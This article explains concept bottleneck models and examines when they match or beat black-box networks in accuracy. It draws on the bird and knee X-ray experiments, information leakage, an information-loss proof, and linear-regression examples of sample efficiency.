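# When concept bottleneck models outperform black-box networks

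## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it is compared with a black box

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties with human names, called concepts, such as "blue wing" or "narrowed joint space". It then predicts the final answer, called the label, from those concepts alone. A black-box model, the ordinary kind of network, predicts the label from the input without predicting concepts first, and its internal numbers need not match anything a person could name.

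Concept bottleneck models are attractive because a radiologist or a birdwatcher can read the middle layer and correct it. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the common view that confining the prediction to the concept layer often makes it less accurate than an opaque network's. Yet in some experiments the bottleneck model has been more accurate than the black box, and the reason is not obvious. It could be the narrow layer itself, the extra labels that come with it, or the person who corrects the concepts at test time.

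### From pixels to species

The bird model that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) takes in a photograph as a grid of 299 by 299 coloured pixels, or about 268,000 numbers. An image-recognition network, Inception-v3, turns these into 112 scores, one for each concept. For a photograph of an American goldfinch, a small yellow bird with black wings, the score for "yellow breast" should be high and the score for "red wing" low. A standard squashing function can convert each score into a probability between 0 and 1.

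The second stage is much simpler, consisting of a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies the 112 concept values by 112 learned weights and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest total. A yellow breast and a black wing raise the goldfinch's total, and a red wing would lower it. Seeing the bird on a thistle would help a birdwatcher identify it, but the model has no legitimate way to use that clue because none of the concepts describes plants.

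In symbols, x is the input, c is the list of k concept values and y is the label. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). The bottleneck is the requirement that ŷ depend on x only through ĉ.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example needs an input, its concept labels and its final label. At test time the model needs only the input. Write L_c for the loss that measures errors on the concepts, summed over all k of them, and L_y for the loss on the label. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes with a black box of the same shape:

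```
independent   g alone:   minimise  Σ L_c(g(x), c)
              f alone:   minimise  Σ L_y(f(c), y)

sequential    g first:   minimise  Σ L_c(g(x), c), then freeze g
              f second:  minimise  Σ L_y(f(g(x)), y)

joint         together:  minimise  Σ [ L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c) ]

black box     together:  minimise  Σ L_y(f(g(x)), y)
```

Under independent training, f is trained on the true concepts but receives predicted ones when it is used. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a weakness. Training doesn't prepare f for g's errors, such as mistaking a reddish-brown belly for a red one.

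Sequential training removes the mismatch by training f on the output of g, including its mistakes, so f can give less weight to a concept that g predicts badly. The concept predictor g is still trained without any signal from the label.

In joint training, f also receives predicted concepts, but the label loss now updates g too and can change the concept values in whatever way helps the final answer. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the true concepts. The joint model approaches the black box as λ shrinks towards zero and the sequential model as λ grows. Among the values of λ that kept concept accuracy high, Koh and colleagues picked the one with the best label accuracy on validation data, which was λ = 1 for their X-ray task and λ = 0.01 for birds.

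### Attributes before deep learning

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits ("bald", "eyeglasses", "round jaw") to help decide whether two photographs show the same person. They ran these classifiers on both faces, and a final classifier compared the two lists of scores. This got 83.62% of pairs right on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs. Adding a second family of classifiers, which measured resemblance to particular reference people, raised the figure to 85.29%. Both results beat every earlier method on the benchmark, so at that point using a layer of named traits improved accuracy. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels for under $5,000.

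In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling's *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which there were no training images. A classifier that has learned "striped" from other animals can recognise a zebra from a written description. The dataset paired 50 animal classes with 85 attributes, and ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* lists 30,475 images.

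Networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon outperformed both kinds of system. Koh and colleagues trace the perceived trade-off between accuracy and human concepts to this result, and say that attribute models remained in use mostly in settings with very few examples. In 2020 they proposed a general method that resizes one layer of any existing network to k units and adds a loss that ties each unit to one concept. A researcher can then train the same architecture with and without concepts and compare the two directly.

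### The birds and the knees

The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset that Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 images of 200 species, about 60 per species, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked each image for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour and beak shape. In 2011, the baseline method of Wah and colleagues named the species correctly in only 10.3% of uncropped images. Error is the share of test images given the wrong species. Caltech warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, the collection on which Koh and colleagues pretrained their networks. The overlap may lower the error rates they measured, but it should do so for both the bottleneck and the black box.

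Koh and colleagues changed the concept labels before using them. A single non-expert had labeled each image, and different workers labeled the same color "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph was given that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112.

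After this step, all images of a species carry identical concept labels, so the concept supervision on CUB amounts to one table of 200 species by 112 attributes. A network that recognises the species can therefore score perfectly on these concepts without detecting any of them in the image. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the uniform labels match the original per-image marks on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some mismatches occur because the bird's pose hides a typical feature, but in nearly two thirds the worker marked a feature that the species-wide label lists as absent. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original per-image marks alone, and the best reached 37.5% species accuracy. Those marks are noisy, so the figure is a rough guide to how much information the concepts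 provide about species, not a strict upper limit.

The second dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. They put all of a patient's X-rays in the same split, with 21,340 observations for training, 3,709 for validation and 11,320 for testing. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard scale radiologists use for severity. It normally runs from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees in the data, so they merged the two grades and used a scale of 0 to 3.

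The ten knee concepts are bone spurs on the femur and tibia, hardening of the bone in the same two places, and narrowing of the joint space, each recorded for the inner and outer sides of the knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight others because at least 95% of X-rays showed no sign of them. They had found that keeping such rare concepts in the bottleneck made the grade predictions worse, so they chose this concept set partly because it worked better.

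Knee concepts describe the individual X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. The concepts are also very closely related to the label, since radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues treated the grade as a number and measured error by root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between the predicted and true grades, with large errors given more weight.

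### The ordinary test results

The usual summary of such a comparison is the accuracy gap, which is the black-box model's accuracy minus the bottleneck model's. A negative gap means the bottleneck model is more accurate. Koh and colleagues reported the following errors on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The ± figures are two standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, % wrong |
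|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 |
| Black box with a k-unit layer | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Black box without that layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |

On the knee task the gap is negative, with the joint and sequential models making about 5% less error than the black box. That is a small gain on a four-point scale, but it is larger than the variation between runs. On the bird task the black box is 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the joint model and more than 6 points more accurate than the other two. Only joint training lets g adjust its concept predictions to improve the label prediction, and on the bird task this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

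The last two rows help separate two possible causes. A bottleneck model differs from a black box in both its narrow layer and its training on concept labels, so comparing the two directly mixes these effects. Removing the narrow layer from the black box made almost no difference, so width alone was not limiting its performance. The multitask model predicts the concepts as a side task, but its label prediction does not have to pass through them. It had the lowest error of any model on the bird task, and on the knee task its difference from the joint bottleneck was within the variation between runs.

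The bottleneck models got only 3 to 4% of the concepts wrong on birds. However, Saralajew and colleagues calculate that a predictor that faithfully reported what each photograph shows would disagree with the uniform labels about 18% of the time. An error of 3% is therefore a sign that the network recognises the species and fills in its typical features.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave a label predictor the ten true concept values for knee X-rays and got an RMSE of 0.16, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 using predicted values. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting the concepts from the X-ray rather than the grade from the concepts.

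These figures are six years old, and newer designs have narrowed the gap on birds. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.7% accuracy on CUB for a black box and 81.8% for a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept with a vector rather than a single number. But when Saralajew and colleagues tried to reconstruct such a model's species predictions from its visible concept scores, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.7%, so part of the model's performance depended on information in the vectors that a user could not see in the scores.

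### Leakage, distribution shift and intervention

This is called leakage, which means that the predicted concept values carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. Leakage can occur even when each concept is predicted as a single number rather than a vector. The concept itself is a yes or a no, but the prediction is usually a number such as 0.83, and the extra precision can encode other information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the formal condition as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition holds when the predicted concept Ĉ is more informative about the label Y than the true concept C is.

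Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage by training knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while a predictor given that concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models must therefore have been passing information other than the concept's value through the bottleneck.

Sequential training does not fully prevent leakage, even though g never receives the label, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a sequential model to tell odd from even using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69% because the concept probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit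 and f used that variation. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always a fault, arguing that when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, a model needs some leakage to be both accurate and correctable.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A common problem is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but not elsewhere. If every robin in the training set has sky behind it, a network can learn to associate sky with the label "robin" and will then misclassify a robin in the grass. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model performs worst. Koh and colleagues tested models under this kind of shift by changing the backgrounds of the CUB bird images.

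A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one supplied by a person at test time. When grading a knee, a radiologist can overwrite the predicted bone-spur value, and f then recomputes the grade from the corrected list. In the bird models where f takes raw scores, no score naturally means "yes" or "no", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They simulated the person in their experiments by taking corrections from the dataset's concept labels, and these interventions improved accuracy on both tasks.

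Correcting a concept in a multitask model does not change its label, because the label does not depend on the concept output, and a black box has no concepts to correct. Intervention therefore gives a bottleneck model information about the test image that the other two models lack, so its score after intervention measures the combined performance of the model and the expert.

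## The case that human concepts always cost accuracy

The argument is that, unless an expert corrects the concepts, a bottleneck model can never be more accurate than the best possible black box. The concept predictor g computes its output only from the input x. A black box receives the same x, so it can compute the same concepts where they help and also use information they leave out. On this view, the bottleneck model will usually be less accurate, because a list of human concepts rarely covers everything in a photograph that is relevant to the answer.

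### Where the assumption came from

Researchers assumed a trade-off between accuracy and readability before concept bottleneck models existed, and one chart has come to represent it. The chart comes from an August 2016 briefing for teams bidding to join an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) plots prediction accuracy against explainability for more than a dozen kinds of model, from deep learning to decision trees. The slide labels explainability "notional", so the chart is an illustration, not a set of measurements.

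DARPA's explainable AI programme sought models that were easier to explain but still performed well. One of its three strategies was to modify deep networks to learn explainable features, which is close to what a concept bottleneck does. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable.

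Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She objects that the chart used to illustrate it isn't based on data, that its axes have no units, and that a real version might unfairly compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its results, it found problems in the data. After several rounds of repairs to the data, the most accurate predictors were simple models with a few meaningful features.

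Other comparisons have found a small loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug research tasks, in which the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by less than 5% on average.

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, such as inspection records, where the inputs already have names and a readable model has to discard little information. Pixels have no such names, and for images she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her objection rules out the chart as evidence, but it doesn't establish whether human concepts reduce accuracy on photographs and X-rays.

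The word "always" is Rudin's description of what other researchers believe. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) quotes Caruana and colleagues saying something close to it about healthcare, that a trade-off "must be made". The claim that concepts reduce accuracy on every task is best treated as a common assumption, since none of these authors defends it in that form. However, a similar claim has been proved.

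### The proof

Let L be any loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let E be the average over the population of inputs and labels.

```
best loss from the input:     R(X)    = min over all h of  E[ L(h(X), Y) ]
best loss from the concepts:  R(g(X)) = min over all f of  E[ L(f(g(X)), Y) ]

1. For any f, the combination h(x) = f(g(x)) is itself a function of x.
2. So any loss that some f achieves from g(X), some h achieves from X.
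3. Therefore R(X) ≤ R(g(X)).
```

The proof holds for any function g, so it covers every possible list of concepts. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a version that also allows g to add random noise. Information theorists call the general result the data processing inequality, and *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states that "there is no benefit in pre-processing the data". Dziugaite and colleagues apply the same reasoning to interpretability of any kind. The interpretable models are a subset of all the models under consideration, so the best of them can't beat the best overall.

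The two losses are equal, whatever L is, when

```
P(Y | g(X)) = P(Y | X)
```

This means the concepts keep all the information in the input about the label. A radiologist who had the ten concept values for a knee would then learn nothing more about its grade from the X-ray.

When the condition fails, the cost depends on the loss. For squared error it follows from an identity in *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (2026), a study of cosmic-ray detectors:

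```
R(g(X)) − R(X) = E[ ( E[Y|X] − E[Y|g(X)] )² ]
```

Suppose that half the knees with a certain set of concept values are plainly grade 1 on the X-ray and the other half are plainly grade 2. The best predictor from the X-ray makes no error on these knees, but the best predictor from the concepts alone guesses 1.5 for all of them and is off by half a grade each time.

Plain accuracy doesn't always fall when information is lost. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) shows that, with two classes, the lowest possible error rate rises only if processing can give the same output for inputs whose best labels differ. A concept layer can therefore discard the sky, the branch and the bird's pose without raising that error rate, as long as it never makes two species look the same.

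CUB meets this weaker condition because, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, no two species have the same set of concept labels. A concept predictor that recognised the species and filled in its typical features would lose no accuracy, and even a single linear layer could turn those features back into the species. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the bird models of Koh and colleagues trailed the black box, since those models failed to learn a mapping that the bottleneck allows.

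That route is easiest, though, when the concept predictor can see the whole bird. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the predictor to small patches of the image, the species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Small patches also make some concepts harder to detect, so tying the scores to the named concepts may not explain the whole drop. Still, 43% is close to what classifiers achieve from the per-image concept labels, which suggests that a concept layer loses a good deal of accuracy when its scores have to correspond roughly to the named concepts.

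### Concepts that people lack

A concept list can include only ideas that people already have, but a strong system may rely on others. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas missing from human play.

They first took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, fed both sets through the network, and measured how many independent directions each set spanned. The two sets were about equally varied as raw input, with 728 directions for AlphaZero's positions and 730 for the human ones. In a late layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 directions and the human ones 7,857. This is indirect evidence, since a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept.

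They then looked for concepts, each defined as a direction that scores consistently higher or consistently lower along the moves AlphaZero chose than along the alternatives it rejected. A concept had to pass two tests. First, training an earlier version of the network on examples of the concept had to make it choose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. Second, the concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. The first test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. One surviving concept is illustrated by a position where most players would capture a piece with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

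A bottleneck built from existing chess concepts might have had no unit for such an idea. But Schut and colleagues also showed positions of this kind to four grandmasters, who then found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. People can learn these concepts, so designers could add them to a concept list. The study doesn't measure what AlphaZero would lose if it had to play through human concepts alone.

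Rudin replies to the general worry about hidden patterns that an interpretable model might find and use the same pattern as the black box. A concept bottleneck can do this only after someone has noticed the pattern, named it and found a way to label it.

### The argument from scale

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a broader conclusion from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a more general method overtakes the hand-built one. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton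 concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering structure and leave out the contents of human minds, which would include a fixed list of 112 bird attributes.

The proof suggests why more data might favour the black box. A trained model's error has two parts: the lowest error that its type of model allows, and the extra error from learning from a limited sample. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the second part can be smaller for the more constrained model when data are scarce, but that it shrinks towards zero as the data grow. That leaves the first part, which can't be lower for the bottleneck model than for the black box.

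Sutton's evidence is historical, however, and the success of search in chess does not test concept labels. A more direct test is to give a bottleneck model a stronger backbone (the large pretrained network that turns an image into internal features) and see whether the accuracy gap grows.

### Current models against their own backbones

The black-box baseline in such tests is usually a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to predict the label directly from the backbone's features. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* compared a concept bottleneck with a linear probe on several backbones. A separate image-text matching model scored how well each concept phrase fitted each image, and the bottleneck learned to reproduce those scores and predict the label from them.

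*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The model converts the image and each class name into concept scores, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

| Source | Dataset and backbone | Bottleneck | Linear probe |
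|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* | Places365, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 47.3 |
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* | ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* | ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageNet, CLIP | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | CUB, CLIP | 75.0 | 84.5 |

The bottleneck is less accurate than the black-box probe in every comparison. On ImageNet100, it makes about 14% more errors than the probe with ResNet-50 and 12% more with the much stronger Perception Encoder, so its relative disadvantage barely changes. The absolute gap shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4, mainly because the probe makes fewer errors with the stronger backbone, so the smaller gap does little to undermine the argument from scale. Both ImageNet100 results are also the best obtained across four scoring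 models, and with the worst one the ResNet-50 bottleneck reached only 85.6% accuracy.

Shi and colleagues found an average gap of 3.94 points across seven datasets. Part of this gap may come from their limit of about five concepts per prediction, which was meant to keep explanations short. They removed the limit in a second test, where the model used a general list of 15,000 concepts and was not trained on the target datasets. The average gap in that test was 9.84 points, and on CUB the bottleneck scored 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list may have lacked the attributes that tell similar birds apart, which is the kind of loss the proof describes.

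Some bottleneck models match their black boxes, but the concepts may contribute little to their accuracy. Many recent designs use one matrix to turn features into concepts and a second to turn concepts into labels. Together these are equivalent to a single matrix, so with a long enough concept list the model can act as an ordinary linear probe. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* demonstrated this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters. The linear bottleneck still scored above 85% on ImageNet100. When the concept predictor included a nonlinear step, which prevents the model from reducing to a linear probe, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points.

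*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a bottleneck that selects a small set of concepts without manual labels. It matched its black-box teacher on most of six datasets, came within two points on two others and beat it on Flowers-102, a flower-recognition task. One such result is enough to refute the claim that human concepts always reduce accuracy, if the claim is about trained models. It doesn't contradict the proof, because the teacher was a particular trained network, not the best possible predictor from pixels.

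### What the proof assumes

The proof compares the best possible predictors, which in effect assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Real networks learn from finite samples, and the network with the lower minimum error may end up further above its minimum than the other does.

The proof also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The inequality holds for a new distribution if both predictors are chosen again for it, but a trained network keeps what it learned from the old one. If the network relied on the sky behind the bird and the sky changes, a concept layer that ignored the sky could do better. A shift can also hurt the bottleneck. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) notes that a feature map trained on one distribution can raise the lowest achievable error on another.

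Finally, the proof assumes that all information about the test case comes from x. *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* shows that a separate measurement can lower the best loss achievable from a given summary of the data, while changing the architecture or training budget cannot. An expert who corrects a concept may supply such a measurement, for example after examining the patient's knee in person. An expert who looks only at the same X-ray adds only what an ideal black box could have extracted from it, though this could still help a real model that has missed something. The simulated expert in the CUB experiments has outside information, because the corrections come from species-wide labels and so depend on the species that the model is trying to predict.

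## The case that concept supervision can raise accuracy

The information-loss proof does not rule out a bottleneck model being more accurate when training examples are few or when the test data differ from the training data. The case for concept supervision (training on concept labels as well as final labels) is that it can help in both situations. Two small examples show how it helps and under what conditions.

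### Many features and few examples

Suppose each input x is a list of 100 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of five concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise. The label y is a number, like a knee grade, and depends mostly on the concepts.

```
concepts:  c = A'x + e           (5 values; e is the concept noise)
label:     y = v'c + u'x + ε     (ε has variance 1)

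v'e adds 0.1 to the variance of y    (noise in the concepts)
u'x adds 0.05 to the variance of y   (signal the concepts miss)
```

For a knee, u'x would be anything on the X-ray that affects the grade but is missing from the concept list. We assume it is uncorrelated with the concepts.

A direct model, standing in for the black box, fits y to x by least squares, choosing the 100 weights that give the smallest squared error on n training examples. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = (Av + u)'x + v'e + ε, so the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. No predictor that uses only x can have an average squared error below 1.1. The excess error is the amount a fitted model adds to that minimum. For normally distributed inputs, Koh and colleagues derive an excess error of σ²d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number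 of weights.

```
direct:      1.1 × 100/(n − 101)

bottleneck:  0.05  +  0.1 × 100/(n − 101)  +  1.05 × 5/(n − 6)
```

The second line is for an independently trained bottleneck that uses least squares at both stages. The 0.05 is the missed signal, which more data cannot remove. The middle term is the error from learning to predict the concepts from 100 features. It is small because the concept noise contributes only 0.1 to the variance of y, while the direct model has to learn its 100 weights from labels with noise of 1.1. The last term is the error from learning how the concepts combine into the label. This stage has only five weights to learn, and its noise is 1.05 because the missed signal acts as extra noise. The formula is approximate because it slightly overstates the last term and omits a small product of the two fitting errors.

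| Training examples | Excess error, direct | Excess error, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.11 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.052 |

With 200 examples, the bottleneck's excess error is about a sixth of the direct model's. The two errors are equal at around 2,000 examples, and by 10,000 the bottleneck's is more than four times the direct model's.

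Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the advantage comes from:

```
direct − bottleneck = 100/(n − 101) − 1.05 × 5/(n − 6) − 0.05
```

Concept noise adds the same error to both models, so it cancels in the comparison. Concept labels reduce the error from the label noise ε, which disturbs 100 weights in the direct model but only five in the bottleneck. This advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the signal missed by the bottleneck stays at 0.05, so the direct model always overtakes it with enough data.

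With a poor concept list, the bottleneck loses its lead at a smaller sample size. With 200 examples, the concepts could miss signal worth up to about 0.96 before this happened, but with 1,000 examples the limit is about 0.11. If the concepts missed nothing, the bottleneck would stay ahead at every sample size, though by a shrinking margin. If ε were zero, there would be no error for the bottleneck to reduce, and it would never be ahead once n was above 101.

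Koh and colleagues sketched a version of this analysis, without the missed signal, as a possible explanation for their knee results. As n grows, they found, the ratio of the two excess errors satisfies

```
excess of bottleneck       (k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²
--------------------   ≤   -------------------
excess of direct              σ_Y² + σ_C²
```

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of features, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise variances of the concepts and the label. With the numbers above the bound is 0.14. If the concepts were as noisy as the label, it would be 0.53. The bottleneck does best when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the final answer. But without a missed signal the direct model can never overtake, so this version can't account for the bird task, where the black box was ahead.

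The table makes the bottleneck look better partly because plain least squares is a weak baseline at 200 examples. If x explained less than 1.11 of the variance in y, always guessing the average would be more accurate than least squares. Real black boxes start from pretrained features and use regularisation, which limits how much the weights can fit noise, so the bottleneck's advantage on real tasks is probably smaller. The bottleneck also had 1,000 concept values that the direct model did not, and the example doesn't show that a narrow layer is the only way to use them.

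### Which concepts to include

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, asked how the choice of concepts affects this trade-off. They require that a model trained on a useful concept set predict better than one trained on the original input when there are few examples, and that each added concept improve predictions when there are many.

Their main theorem is about bottlenecks built on CLIP, the image-and-caption network, which turns an image into a list of d numbers called an embedding. Each concept is a direction in the space of embeddings, and an image's concept score measures how far it lies along that direction. The theorem assumes that the embeddings spread out equally in all directions and that the label is an exact linear function of the embedding, with no noise. The output layer is linear and fitted by least squares. For n examples, with n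 no larger than d, and k concepts, the theorem gives

```
R_concepts = [ 1 − n(d − k)/((d + 2)(d − 1)) ] × R_direct
             + n [ 1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1)) ] × ε_miss
```

Here R is the expected squared error and ε_miss is the part of the label's signal that lies outside the directions the concepts cover, like the 0.05 in the linear example. The factor in front of R_direct is below 1 and is smallest when k is small, which favours a short list. The factor in front of ε_miss grows with n, so missing information matters more as the dataset grows. A designer should therefore cut marginal concepts only when examples are few. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar saw this pattern on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where short lists did better with small training sets and longer lists with large ones.

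The formula is a guide to the direction of these effects, not their size. One step of the proof replaces the pseudoinverse (used to solve least-squares problems) of a matrix product with the product of the separate pseudoinverses, and the two are not equal in general. For example, with d = 100, five concepts, no missed signal and no label noise, five distinct examples are normally enough to determine the five weights. The error at n = 50 should therefore be zero, but the formula gives 53% of the direct model's error.

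For normally distributed inputs and a signal with variance 1, the direct model's expected error is exactly 1 − n/d, and the concept model's is ε_miss × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) once n exceeds k + 1. Suppose there are 100 features and the five concepts miss a tenth of the signal. With 10 examples, the direct model's error is 0.90 and the concept model's is 0.23. The two errors are equal just before 90 examples, and at 100 the direct model has no error while the concept model's is still about 0.11. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds, but the benefit of a short, complete list of concepts is larger than it implies. The exact formulas also show that concepts can help without any label noise, provided there are fewer examples than features.

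A concept has to be detectable as well as relevant. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that least squares shrinks the weight on a noisy score. If the noise has the same variance as the true concept value, the weight falls by half, and the weights on accurately measured concepts shift too. This could partly explain why Koh and colleagues' models graded knees more accurately after they dropped eight rare concepts, which the models could not predict accurately.

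### The cost of learning the concepts

At 200 examples, more than half of the bottleneck's excess error in the linear example (0.10 out of 0.18) comes from learning to predict the concepts. This part of the error grows in proportion to the number of raw features, which would be a serious problem for photographs.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, show that the cost can be far lower if the network already has a suitable representation. They assume that earlier training, without concept labels, has produced a disentangled representation, a list of d numbers that each track one underlying factor, such as an object's position or the colour of a spotlight. Nobody knows which number belongs to which named concept, or how their scales correspond. The concept labels are needed only to match them up. To do this, Fokkema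 and colleagues fit each concept to all d numbers at once, with a penalty that pushes the weights on irrelevant numbers towards zero. A sufficient number of labelled examples is

```
n ≥ 64 c² σ² [ p + √(8p · log(d/δ)) + 8 · log(d/δ) ] / E²
```

where σ² is the noise in the concept labels, p is the number of terms used to convert one scale to the other, E is the permitted error and δ sets the permitted chance of failure. The constant c depends on how strongly the d numbers are correlated, and the theorem requires those correlations to be weak. The important part is that d appears only inside a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 numbers to 1,000 raises the requirement by a factor of about 1.8. In the linear example, a hundredfold increase in features would call for roughly a hundred times as many examples to learn the concepts equally well.

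How well the concepts are matched depends heavily on the representation. In a simulation with ten factors, the linear method of Fokkema and colleagues matched 97% of the concepts correctly from 10 labelled examples when the representation separated the factors well. When the representation separated them poorly, the method matched 44%, and it still made 2% errors with 1,000 examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover the label.

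### What general learning theory can prove

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) expresses the general argument that a constrained model can learn from fewer examples as a bound on test error. The bound's two terms are the training error and the square root of the model class's complexity divided by the number of examples. A constraint improves the bound if it reduces the complexity term by more than it raises the training error. The paper applies the bound to a new kind of concept bottleneck and an ordinary one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also derives a bound that favours its own variant over the ordinary design. Neither result covers black-box networks.

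*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) directly compares networks with and without a bottleneck in a very simple case, three-layer networks with no nonlinear steps. It assumes Bayesian learning, which averages over all plausible weights instead of choosing one set. The expected error then falls roughly as λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of weights, but it can take other values for neural networks, where many different weights can produce the same predictions. Hayashi and Sawada found that adding the bottleneck drastically changes how the error behaves compared with a standard network, while a multitask version doesn't.

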